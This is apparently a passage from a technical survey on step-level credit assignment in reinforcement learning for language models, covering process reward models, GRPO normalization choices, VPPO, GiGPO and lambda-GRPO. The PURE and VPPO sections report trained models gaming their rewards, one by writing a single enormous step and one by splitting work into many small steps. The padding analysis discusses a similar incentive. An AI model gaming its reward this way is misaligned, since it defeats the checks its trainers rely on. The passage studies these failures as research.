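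*Rewarding Progress* treats VinePPO as the special case $\mu = \pi$ and predicts smaller gains from it than from a well-chosen prover. This prediction rests on the theory and the hidden-sequence experiment, which both assume exact advantages. VinePPO's results show that noise reduction alone can help a lot when the alternative is a poor critic.

### Progress in the facts an agent collects

Sampling continuations is harder for an agent whose environment can't return to an earlier state. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) instead estimates progress from the ordinary group of responses. Its agent, FactAgent, searches an index of Wikipedia to answer questions. After a search, it can save the facts it found in a store, and it later answers from that store.

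Training code groups facts that mean the same thing. If a fact appears in $N$ of the group's responses and $S$ of those are correct, its utility is

$$v = \frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1} - \bar R,$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's success rate. The potential of a state is the hyperbolic tangent of the summed utilities of the facts in the store, which keeps it between −1 and 1. When the agent stores new facts, the change in potential becomes step credit. The storing step gets 80% of it and the search that found the facts gets 20%. Half of this credit is then added directly to the normalized outcome advantage.

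For example, suppose four of eight responses are correct, and a fact appears in three correct responses and one wrong one. Its utility is 3.5/5 − 0.5 = 0.2. If an agent stores this fact first, the potential rises from 0 to about 0.20. This adds 0.08 to the storing step's advantage and 0.02 to the search step's, which are modest adjustments compared with the outcome advantages of +1 and −1.

The shaping theorem doesn't support the claim that the method is policy-invariant. The method uses differences in potential, but each step gets only its own difference, and the final potential isn't zero. The utilities also measure association, so a fact may look useful because agents already on the right track tended to find it.

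Small groups cause a further problem. A fact that appears once, in a correct response, gets 1.5/2 − 0.5 = 0.25, which is more than the fact that appeared in three correct responses out of four. If every response in the group is wrong, every fact gets a positive utility of $0.5/(N+1)$, which is highest for the rarest facts. Outcome advantages are zero in such a group, so the remaining signal encourages the agent to store more facts, and more unusual ones. If every response is right, every fact gets a negative utility. Replacing the fixed prior of one half with the group's own success rate would make the utilities zero in both cases.

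Even so, the measured gains are large. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on seven question-answering benchmarks. Multi-hop questions require combining several facts.

| Training | Single-hop (%) | Multi-hop (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.5 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| No credit passed back to searches | 50.6 | 38.7 | 45.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 47.5 | 31.4 | 40.5 |

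The drop in the middle row illustrates a weakness of one-step credit. A search changes nothing in the store, so its own progress is zero, and its benefit appears only when the agent stores what it found. One-step credit needs a rule to pass that benefit back to the search, which summed returns would do automatically. Here the rule added almost six points.

The 10.7-point gap between the full method and outcome-only training probably overstates how much progress credit would help other agents. Search-R1, which trains on outcomes without a fact store, averaged 43.2% with the same base model, so FactAgent does unusually badly when only the outcome is rewarded. FactAgent has to learn to store facts before it can answer from them, and its coverage of the relevant facts showed no clear upward trend with the outcome reward alone. With step credit, coverage rose by nearly 40% from its starting level.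 The best competing agent, ReSearch, averaged 48.0%, 3.2 points below the full method, although it used Google Search instead of the Wikipedia index.

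## Baselines and normalization of step scores

GRPO compares the responses in a group using one number per response when the reward is for the outcome, but several when each step is scored. Because some responses have more steps than others, the choice of what to average can change which response the update favours.

### Process-supervised GRPO

Shao and colleagues pool the scores of all steps of all responses in the group. Write $\mu$ for the mean of that pool and $\sigma$ for its standard deviation. Each score is normalized, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward:

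$$\tilde u_{i,k} = \frac{u_{i,k} - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat A_{i,k} = \sum_{j=k}^{K_i} \tilde u_{i,j}.$$

Here $i$ indexes the response and $K_i$ is its number of steps. The eight scores in responses A and B have a mean of 0.725 and a standard deviation of about 0.277. Normalization changes a score of 0.9 to +0.63, 0.8 to +0.27, 0.2 to −1.89 and 0.3 to −1.53. The table compares the resulting advantages with those from two alternatives.

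| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Normalize the scores, then sum | +1.53, +0.90, +0.63 | −1.53, −2.16, −2.80, −3.43, −1.53 |
| Sum the scores, then normalize | +1.02, +0.09, −0.74 | +1.64, +0.71, −0.22, −1.15, −1.36 |

Process-supervised GRPO (middle row) gives Response B's faulty fourth step the most negative advantage. The three good steps before it also get negative advantages, because each step's advantage is the sum of its own normalized score and those of all later steps. The third step gets −2.80 despite its score of 0.9. The first gets only −1.53 because its sum includes two more good steps, which partly offset the bad ones.

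The bottom row shows the result of summing the step scores first and then subtracting the average return-to-go. That average is close to a true baseline, so subtracting it preserves the objective, which is the summed score, and Response B wins on that measure. Subtracting the average step score instead penalizes each step, which changes the objective and, in this example, puts the correct response ahead.

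### Step count and the size of the update

Summing the normalized scores over a whole response gives the advantage of its first step:

$$\hat A_{i,1} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{K_i}(u_{i,k} - \mu) = \frac{K_i\,(\bar u_i - \mu)}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the response's own mean score. The sign depends only on whether its steps are better than the group's average step. The size grows with the number of steps. Response A is 0.142 above the pooled mean over three steps, and Response B is 0.085 below it over five, so both totals come to 0.425 before the division. (They must match in a group of two, because the totals of a group always add up to zero.)

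Padding can still raise a response's total. In a large group, adding five restatements to Response B would barely change $\mu$ and $\sigma$. If they stay fixed, each restatement adds 0.63 and Response B's total rises from −1.53 to +1.62, just above Response A's. The incentive to pad weakens as padding becomes more common, because a restatement scored 0.9 adds nothing once the average step also scores 0.9. When a response's next step would score below $\mu$, the incentive is instead to stop early.

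*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) still sums the step rewards but chooses them so that they mostly cancel. A language model judges the steps of a solution, and the code merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one "thought". In a correct solution, each correct thought before the last earns $+r$ and each incorrect one earns $-r$. The last thought earns only the normalized outcome reward.

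Because correct and incorrect thoughts alternate, every token in a correct thought gets its outcome-only advantage, and every token in an incorrect thought gets $r$ less. If the outcome advantage is +1 and $r$ is 0.5, tokens in a correct thought, the incorrect thought after it and the next correct thought get +1, +0.5 and +1 respectively. Adding more correct steps to a correct thought doesn't change these advantages. In a wrong solution, only the thoughts that the final answer relies on keep the negative advantage, and the others get zero.

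With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 50.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after 140 updates, while outcome-only GRPO averaged 49.6% after 850. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the method averaged 67.2% after 214 updates and GRPO averaged 65.3% after 400. The update counts somewhat overstate the method's efficiency, because He and colleagues discard solutions that receive no step reward and so sample more solutions than they train on.

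### PURE's two baselines

For the outcome reward, PURE uses REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts from each response's reward the mean reward of the other responses in the group. *Stop Summation* describes two ways to extend this baseline to step rewards, and they led to very different models.

PURE uses a token-level baseline. It sums the returns-to-go at every token of the other responses, averages these sums over those responses and divides by the maximum response length of 8,192 tokens. It then subtracts the result once from each token's return-to-go.

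The rejected version is a step-level baseline. It takes the other responses' average reward per step, $b$, and subtracts it from each step's reward before summing. With $u^*$ for PURE's transformed rewards, the process part of the advantage becomes

$$\sum_{j=k}^{K_i}\left(u^*_{i,j} - b\right) = \sum_{j=k}^{K_i} u^*_{i,j} - b\,(K_i - k + 1).$$

So $b$ again acts as a penalty on each step. A good step's own score can offset this penalty under process-supervised GRPO, but not under PURE, because PURE's transformed rewards add up to roughly the lowest score however many steps there are.

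Response A's transformed rewards total 0.84. Suppose $b$ is 0.2. Written in three steps, the response gets 0.84 − 0.6 = 0.24 at its first step. The same solution in ten steps with the same total would get −1.16, and in a single step it would get 0.64. The model duly learned to write one step with an enormous number of tokens, which leaves the PRM no process to evaluate. (If $b$ were negative, as it can be with PURE's PRM when most responses contain mistakes, the formula would favour more steps instead.)

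*Stop Summation* says that dividing the token-level baseline by the maximum length instead of each response's own length avoids a length bias. This precaution seems unnecessary, because any number computed only from the other responses is a valid baseline, whatever it was divided by, as long as the code subtracts it once per token. The divisor does affect noise. If responses average 800 tokens, dividing by 8,192 makes the baseline about a tenth of the average return, so subtracting it removes little noise.

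The PURE paper also compares four advantage estimators on Qwen2.5-7B, using both PRM scores and verified answers, and chooses RLOO. The other three were GAE with a learned critic, GRPO with division by the standard deviation, and a version of REINFORCE++ that subtracted no baseline. All four performed similarly for the first 150 updates. REINFORCE++ had a spike at around update 220. GAE converged a little more slowly but was slightly steadier over the last 50 updates, and it needed about 30% more time for the forward and backward passes.

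These training curves come from one model, so they aren't enough to rank the four estimators precisely. But all four lasted far longer in training with min-form credit than a related model did with plain summing. The rule for combining step scores therefore appears to matter more than the choice of estimator.

### Choosing which steps to compare

Process-supervised GRPO compares each step's score with the scores of every other step written for the prompt. This gives the largest sample, but it treats an opening line and a final calculation as if they were alternatives.

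Comparing steps at the same position would remove differences between early and late steps. The position is known before the model writes the step, so the average return at that position in the other responses is a valid baseline. But responses have different lengths and reach the same idea at different points. In the running example, Response B's fourth step has no counterpart because Response A has only three steps. The group mean at that position would equal the faulty step's own return, giving it an advantage of zero.

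The most meaningful comparison is between actions taken from the same state. For text, two responses stop sharing a state as soon as one token differs. In agent tasks, a web page or a room in a simulated house can recur even when the transcripts differ. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that uses these repeated states. GiGPO runs eight attempts at the same task, finds every environment state that occurs more than once, and compares the discounted returns of the actions taken there. It adds the resulting step advantage, with equal weight, to GRPO's usual advantage for the whole attempt.

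For example, an agent shopping online opens the wrong item from a page of results, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. Another agent clicks to the next page from the same results and fails. If the purchase earns a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.95, the three actions on the results page have returns of 0.86 for the wrong item, 0.95 for the right one and 0 for the next page. Subtracting their mean gives +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. The order is correct, but opening the wrong item still gets a positive weight because the agent recovered and the detour reduced the return only from 0.95 to 0.86.

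Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO, divided by standard deviation | GiGPO, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | 86.1 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
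| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 90.2 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 72.8 | 75.2 |

This change produces large gains without a PRM or extra sampling. The gains depend on states recurring, as they did in ALFWorld, where fewer than 35% of the state groups contained just one action. Early in training, more than 20% of the groups had ten or more actions, partly because the untrained agent kept repeating useless ones. Late in training, most groups had six to eight, or about one visit per attempt.

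Exact state matches are rarer on the open web. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that answer obscure questions through many searches. Each training question comes with a list of the factual claims needed to answer it, and a search earns credit for each claim it is the first to support. The state is the set of claims the agent has already found, so two attempts that have found the same claims are in the same state, even if their transcripts differ.

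Comparing all steps for a question would be noisy here. If a question has four claims, a step taken before any are found can still collect a return of up to 1, while a step taken after three are found can collect at most 0.25. The later step would look poor merely because most of the work was done. But attempts find claims in different orders, so exact matches are often scarce. *EG-GRPO* therefore uses the narrowest comparison set that is large enough:

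- steps from attempts that have found exactly the same claims
- if there are too few of those, steps from attempts that have found the same number of claims
- if there are still too few, all steps for the question.

A 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.3% across the five benchmarks with this fallback, 31.6% when comparing all steps for the question regardless of state, and 30.1% when using only exact state matches. Outcome-only GRPO averaged 27.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having step rewards at all, since comparing all steps achieved over four of the five points gained. GiGPO averaged 24.8% with the same model, below GRPO. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it averaged 31.2% against GRPO's 30.6%. Its advantage on ALFWorld and WebShop doesn't carry over to tasks where states rarely repeat.

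### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. With a binary outcome reward and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation in a large group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. If seven of eight responses are correct, the division roughly triples the wrong one's advantage, from −0.875 to −2.65. In an even split, it only doubles the advantages, from ±0.5 to ±1. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", removes the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the reason as a difficulty bias towards prompts whose responses are nearly all correct or nearly all wrong.

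*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out what the division does to the objective. Without it, training raises the average success rate. With it, and with large groups, training raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, whose derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\,2\arcsin\sqrt{p} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This weight is 2 at a success rate $p$ of one half and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Raising a prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% therefore counts roughly four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%. Both objectives are highest when the model solves every prompt, so the division is better described as a choice of priorities than as an error. Prompts with success rates near 0 or 1 still don't dominate the batch, because the average magnitude of a normalized advantage is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$.

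GiGPO's results don't show which choice is better. Feng and colleagues conclude that leaving out the division helps on harder tasks, and doing so added 2.4 points on WebShop at both model sizes. But the standard deviation between training runs there was 3 to 4.5 points, and the version with the division did slightly better on ALFWorld.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out a problem that the division doesn't fix. Groups in which every response fails give no signal, so the groups that do give one overstate the success rate on hard prompts. At a true rate of 5%, groups of eight with at least one success average about 15%. A correct response in such a group is therefore compared with too high a mean and gets too little credit. This bias is within the groups that remain, and without the division, averaging over all groups still gives the right direction if those with no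 signal count as zero.

Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier with step scores than with outcome rewards. If every response is correct, outcome advantages are all zero, but a PRM will still give slightly different scores. Suppose one correct response scores 0.92, 0.91 and 0.92, and another scores 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90. The standard deviation is 0.008, and process-supervised GRPO gives their first steps advantages of +2.45 and −2.45. These are larger than the ±1.53 that separated a correct response from a wrong one, even though the score differences are probably noise. Leaving out the division, or setting a minimum for $\sigma$, avoids this.

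### Dividing by response length

Even without shaping, GRPO's division by response length favours longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones, because each token in a longer response gets a smaller share of the penalty or reward. Dr. GRPO removes this length bias as well, and *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO when responses get longer without getting more accurate.

In process-supervised GRPO, dividing by length has another effect, because the first-step advantage already grows with the number of steps. If a step averages $m$ tokens, the response has $K_i m$ tokens, and the weight on a token of the first step is

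$$\frac{K_i(\bar u_i - \mu)}{\sigma} \cdot \frac{1}{K_i m} = \frac{\bar u_i - \mu}{\sigma m}.$$

The number of steps cancels, so the first tokens of each response get a value proportional to its mean minus the pooled mean. With 40-token steps, Response A's first tokens get +0.0128 and Response B's get −0.0077. The padded Response B gets +0.0041, well below Response A, whereas it exceeded Response A when $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stayed fixed.

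If a trainer removes the division by response length, as Dr. GRPO does, but keeps process-supervised advantages, step count regains its full effect, including the reward for padding. But keeping the division makes the weight depend on tokens per step, so short steps count for more.

### Step-level credit hidden in outcome-only GRPO

Outcome-only GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but the overall update can still treat steps differently. Suppose three of four responses to a prompt begin with the same line, and only one of those three succeeds. The fourth begins differently and succeeds. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1, so those on the shared line sum to −1, while the rest of the successful response that begins with it gets +1.

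The shared line occurs three times in the same state, so its gradient is the same each time and its weights add up to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, an average of −1/3. This average equals the advantage the line would get if its reward were the success rate of the responses that contain it, (1/3 − 1/2) / (1/2) = −1/3.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that whenever responses in a group share an opening, outcome-only GRPO produces the same update as a method that scores each shared stretch by the average outcome of the responses containing it. The proof assumes one update per batch and the same length divisor for all tokens in the group. The implied step score is the same kind of estimate as *Math-Shepherd*'s soft labels, but is computed from responses the trainer has already sampled.

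When a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on mathematics with six responses per group, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no shared openings. With 36 responses per group, all 1,100 groups had them. However, a single shared token is enough to count, so a stock opening phrase would produce much the same figures. The share of tokens in common openings also rose during training as the responses became more alike. Tokens after the last shared point are still scored only by the outcome. The theorem only describes information that GRPO already uses, so it doesn't make a good PRM redundant.

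Sullivan and Koller consider the factor of three a defect. If a shared opening has a below-average success rate, GRPO lowers its probability once for every response that contains it, even if one of them is the best response in the group. Their fix, $\lambda$-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of responses that share that token's stretch of text. In the example, this changes the shared line's total weight from −1 to −1/3.

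One test of this used a small tree in which the model turns left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1. In one setting, the seven other paths with the same first turn earned −1, and the eight paths on the other side earned 0.7. Models trained with standard GRPO found the best path early but had stopped taking it by the last 50 updates in all five runs. Models trained with $\lambda$-GRPO took it 75% of the time. Across six settings, models took the best path 0% to 40% of the time with GRPO and 36% to 75% of the time with $\lambda$-GRPO.

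The factor is probably not a defect in GRPO's estimate. An opening that the policy writes three times as often contributes three times as much to expected return, so it should get three times the weight. In the tree, the paths that follow the best path's first turn average −0.75, so a model that turns at random gains by avoiding that turn, and an exact gradient would also favor avoiding it. $\lambda$-GRPO changes how strongly the objective favors whatever currently works on average. This can help exploration, but the updates no longer follow the gradient of expected reward.

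On real mathematics problems, $\lambda$-GRPO beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons across two models, two KL penalty strengths and five benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model and KL coefficient | Before training | GRPO | $\lambda$-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 0 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 0.04 | 51.8 | 53.9 | 57.4 |
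| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, 0.04 | 8.1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |

All four $\lambda$-GRPO models also reached a higher peak on held-out problems in fewer updates, and on average they needed less than half as many. The largest gain, 7.4 points, comes partly from a weak comparison, since standard GRPO without a KL penalty left that model worse than it was before training. Two of the five benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, and the Llama model solves so few problems that its averages move by a point when one or two answers change.

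## Combining step scores with the outcome reward

When a program can check the final answer, trainers usually keep the outcome reward and add step scores to it. In PURE, verified answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep training from collapsing. Step scores can show which part of a response led to a wrong answer. Trainers can combine the two signals into a single reward for the whole response, add them in one return, or compute an advantage from each and then combine the advantages.

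### Where the two signals meet

The simplest version puts one blended reward on the last token. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, restate a formula from Zou and colleagues that averages the step scores and mixes the average with the outcome $R$:

$$R^{\mathrm{mix}} = \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k + (1-\lambda)R.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE. Every token in the response gets the same credit.

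To keep credit for individual steps, the code can leave each score on its own step with a weight of $\alpha$, put the outcome reward on the last token, and sum everything into one return:

$$G_k = R + \alpha\sum_{j=k}^{K} u_j.$$

It can also compute an advantage from each signal, with separate baselines and scales, and add them at the end:

$$A_k = A^{\mathrm{out}} + \alpha A^{\mathrm{step}}_k.$$

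The table applies these formulas to Responses A and B with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$. The last row uses GRPO's outcome advantage and the pooled step advantages from process-supervised GRPO.

| | Response A (correct) | Response B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Blended reward | 0.93 for every step | 0.32 for every step |
| One return | 1.52, 1.34, 1.18 | 0.64, 0.46, 0.28, 0.10, 0.06 |
| Added advantages | 1.31, 1.18, 1.13 | −1.31, −1.43, −1.56, −1.69, −1.31 |

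The first two rows show values before subtracting any baseline. In this group of two, GRPO would normalize the blended rewards to +1 and −1, so the PRM would have no effect. Adding the advantages instead gives the faulty fourth step the largest penalty.

### When a wrong response outranks a right one

With one return, Response B's total exceeds Response A's if $3.2\alpha > 2.6\alpha + 1$, which happens once $\alpha$ is above 1/0.6, or about 1.67. In general, a wrong response with summed score $S_w$ outranks a right one with summed score $S_c$ when

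$$\alpha\,(S_w - S_c) > 1.$$

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and no response has more than $n$ steps, the sums can't differ by more than $n$. Any $\alpha$ up to $1/n$ is therefore safe, or up to 0.2 for five steps and 0.01 for a hundred.

Padding lowers the threshold enough that Response B, with its five restatements, outranks Response A at the weights Gao and colleagues used, which correspond to $\alpha = 0.2$.

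Averaging the scores removes the dependence on length. In the blended reward, a wrong response wins only if

$$\lambda\,(\bar u_w - \bar u_c) > 1 - \lambda,$$

where $\bar u_w$ and $\bar u_c$ are the average scores of the wrong and right responses. The averages can differ by at most 1, so any $\lambda$ up to one half is safe. At $\lambda = 0.8$, a wrong response needs an average more than 0.25 higher.

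These bounds preserve only the order of individual responses. A less accurate policy can still get a higher average reward if its step scores are high enough, as can also happen when shaping totals differ between responses.

Blending has also done poorly in practice. Liu and colleagues trained three models with it, and the models' average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.1 points below that of GRPO with the outcome reward alone. They note that this agrees with the results of Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Correctness*.

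A cap on the total step reward gives a similar bound without averaging. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with rule-based checks on intermediate work, such as whether an equation holds or a quoted source contains the claimed text. The check rewards for each attempt add up to $P$, which is at most 1, and the full return is $wR + (1-w)P$. If the outcome reward $R$ is 0 or 1 and $w$ is at least one half, a wrong attempt can't get a higher return than a right one.

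After 50 outcome-only updates, however, they draw a new $w$ between 0 and 1 for each prompt, so about half of the groups have no such protection. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 60.2%, compared with 57.7% for ordinary GRPO. The protection may matter less when the step rewards come from checks that are hard to fool.

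### Joint and separate normalization

GRPO's division by the standard deviation complicates the choice of weight. The code can add the rewards first and normalize the total (joint normalization), or normalize each reward within the group and then add the results (separate normalization). For a response with average step score $\bar u_i$, separate normalization gives

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} + \alpha\,\frac{\bar u_i - \mu_u}{\sigma_u},$$

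where the means and standard deviations are those of the group's outcomes and average scores.

Take four responses, two right and two wrong, whose average step scores are nearly equal. The table uses $\alpha = 1$.

| Outcome | Average step score | Joint normalization | Separate normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | +1.02 | +1.45 |
| 1 | 0.88 | +0.98 | −0.34 |
| 0 | 0.91 | −0.98 | +0.34 |
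| 0 | 0.89 | −1.02 | −1.45 |

The scores span only 0.03, which could easily be noise. Yet separate normalization gives one incorrect response a positive advantage and one correct response a negative advantage, because dividing by $\sigma_u$ rescales any spread to the same size.

An $\alpha$ of at most $\sqrt{2/G}$ prevents a wrong response from ranking above a right one in a group of $G$, whatever the step scores are. This holds because two values in the group can't differ by more than $\sqrt{2G}$ standard deviations, and normalized right and wrong outcomes always differ by at least 2. The bound is 0.5 for a group of eight and about 0.18 for a group of 64.

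Joint normalization has the opposite weakness. *Decomposer* (2026) points out that a reward with high variance can dominate the total even if the trainer gave the other rewards substantial weights. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the outcomes and 0.011 for the step scores, so the step scores barely affect the result. This is desirable if the differences between step scores are noise, but otherwise it wastes most of the information in them.

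When all the outcomes agree, however, joint normalization bases the advantages entirely on the step scores. If all four responses were wrong, their advantages would be +0.45, −1.34, +1.34 and −0.45. The difference between scores of 0.91 and 0.89 would produce an advantage gap of 1.79, compared with 0.04 in the mixed group.

A smaller weight on the step scores doesn't help, because it shrinks the numerator and the standard deviation equally. Xu and colleagues derive this for their returns. Write $S_i$ for the check rewards that attempt $i$ still collects from the current turn onward. When all outcomes are equal, its advantage is

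$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}(S)}{\mathrm{std}(S) + \epsilon/(1-w)}.$$

The weight $w$ appears only next to $\epsilon$, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Separate normalization at least keeps the factor $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.2$ the largest advantage in the all-wrong group would be 0.27 instead of 1.34.

Xu and colleagues welcome the extra signal because it lets an agent improve its intermediate work on questions it already answers correctly. But with a learned PRM, the score differences may be mostly noise, as in process-supervised GRPO.

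### The evidence for separate normalization

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue for separate normalization. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, normalizes each reward within the group, adds the weighted results, and rescales the sums across the whole batch.

The motivating example has two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. The first response earns neither reward. Joint normalization gives the pair −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second response earns one reward or both. Separate normalization gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the second response earns both, so a response that meets both goals gets a larger update than one that meets only one.

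They also claim that separate normalization recovers differences between responses with equal totals. In their example, three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. But with equal weights, the two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so the combined advantages are still zero.

The experiments favour GDPO more clearly. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for output format. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

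| Training | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format, possibly because the format reward ranges only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3. When responses tie on correctness, the division amplifies their differences in format reward, and without it training pushes the model toward the format much more weakly. This amplification is harmful for noisy PRM scores but useful here because the format check is reliable.

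The math experiments combined a correctness reward with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.8% on AIME problems before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO, and 23.1% after training with GRPO. Both methods made responses much shorter, and GDPO's advantage was mainly that it avoided GRPO's loss of accuracy.

None of these rewards came from a PRM. The results support separate normalization for rewards that vary little but measure what they are intended to measure. They don't show whether it helps with noisy step scores.

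*Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) compared ways to scale process rewards. Training rewards rose steadily with its own method, ReNorm. The three alternatives sometimes led to collapse: using raw step rewards, rescaling their total to the range of the outcome reward, and adding their sum to the outcome reward. The training curves show that the choice of scale affects stability, but a rising training reward doesn't by itself show that task performance improved.

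A more selective option, used in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is to centre the step scores only among wrong responses, so that fluent but wrong reasoning doesn't get a bonus on average. In the group of four, the wrong responses' scores of 0.91 and 0.89 would become +0.01 and −0.01, so the PRM would only rank the wrong responses against one another.

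### Crediting the correct start of a failed response

Adding scores treats each one as an amount to maximize, but PRM benchmarks mostly test the narrower ability to find the first incorrect step. *Save the Good Prefix* uses the PRM only to find that step. Its method, verifiable prefix policy optimization (VPPO), leaves correct responses as they are. In a wrong response, it finds the first step scoring below 0.8 and gives credit for the part before it.

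A correct response gets a reward of 1 on its last token. A wrong one gets $\alpha = 0.5$ on the last token of its rewarded prefix, so the return-to-go at token $t$ of response $i$ is

$$G_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is correct,} \\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and } t \text{ is in the rewarded prefix,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

VPPO averages these values over the tokens of each response, then over the group, and subtracts that group mean from every token's return. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which can take extreme values once the returns are no longer just 0 and 1. For more capable models, such as instruction-tuned ones, it also raises any negative advantage in a rewarded prefix to zero.

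Response B's first score below 0.8 is on the fourth step. If all steps have the same length and the whole correct prefix earns credit, Response B's average return is 0.5 × 3/5 = 0.3. Response A's is 1, so the group mean is 0.65.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, not divided | +0.5 on every step | −0.5 on every step |
| VPPO | +0.35 on every step | −0.15, −0.15, −0.15, −0.65, −0.65 |
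| VPPO with no negative prefix credit | +0.35 on every step | 0, 0, 0, −0.65, −0.65 |

VPPO puts most of the penalty on the faulty step and the steps after it. If every response in the group is wrong, the outcome reward gives no signal, but VPPO can still favour responses whose first mistake comes later.

Every wrong response with a non-empty rewarded prefix earns exactly 0.5, whether the prefix is one step or ten, so that preference for longer correct prefixes doesn't come from the total reward. The reward's location depends on where the next mistake occurs, so later steps can still move it after the model finishes the prefix. As with Delta, the update treats the earlier reward as settled anyway. A good step moves the reward forward and gets credit for it, while a mistake leaves the reward at an earlier step and gets no credit.

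Among 3,000 wrong responses sampled during training, 88% had at least one step that the PRM scored as correct, and on average 34% of the steps came before the first error. Liu and colleagues also tested whether these correct prefixes were useful. On 8 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 32 ordinary attempts failed, but at least one continuation from a correct prefix succeeded. This somewhat overstates the value of the prefixes, because each one got 32 continuations, or up to 1,024 further attempts per problem.

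The model also learned to exploit the prefix reward. VPPO identifies steps by literal markers such as "Step 3", so the model could move more tokens into the rewarded prefix by splitting the work before a mistake into many small steps. Shortening the rewarded prefix from the end, by the number of tokens in the prompt, greatly reduced this exploitation. Liu and colleagues call this length an empirical choice that is unlikely to be best everywhere.

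The table compares VPPO with the blended reward and with a method called RTS by average accuracy, in percent, over eight mathematics benchmarks. RTS bases the reward for a wrong response on the fraction of its steps before the first error, and it gives every token the same credit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Blended reward | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
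| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO on every model. It also raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 128 attempts at AIME problems by 2.5 to 6.6 points, which fits the idea that VPPO preserves promising approaches that happened to fail. All three process-based methods use step information, so the comparison suggests that assigning it to the right part of the response matters more than just having it.

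### Paying for reasoning only when the answer is right

Gating takes the opposite approach to VPPO and ignores the process score of every failed response. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, use it for programming. Their reward model gives one score $q$ between 0 and 1 to the reasoning that precedes the code. It learned from pairs in which a language model had improved or damaged a piece of reasoning. The reward is

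$$r = R_{\mathrm{format}} + R + \mathbf{1}[R = 1]\, q,$$

where $R$ is 1 only if the code passes every test. The same gate works with an average of PRM step scores in place of $q$. With equal format rewards, no wrong response can outrank a right one.

The gate has no effect on groups in which every response fails. When every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only through $q$. Fan and colleagues count this as a benefit because such groups provide no learning signal in outcome-only training. But dividing by the standard deviation then gives the process score full weight, as before.

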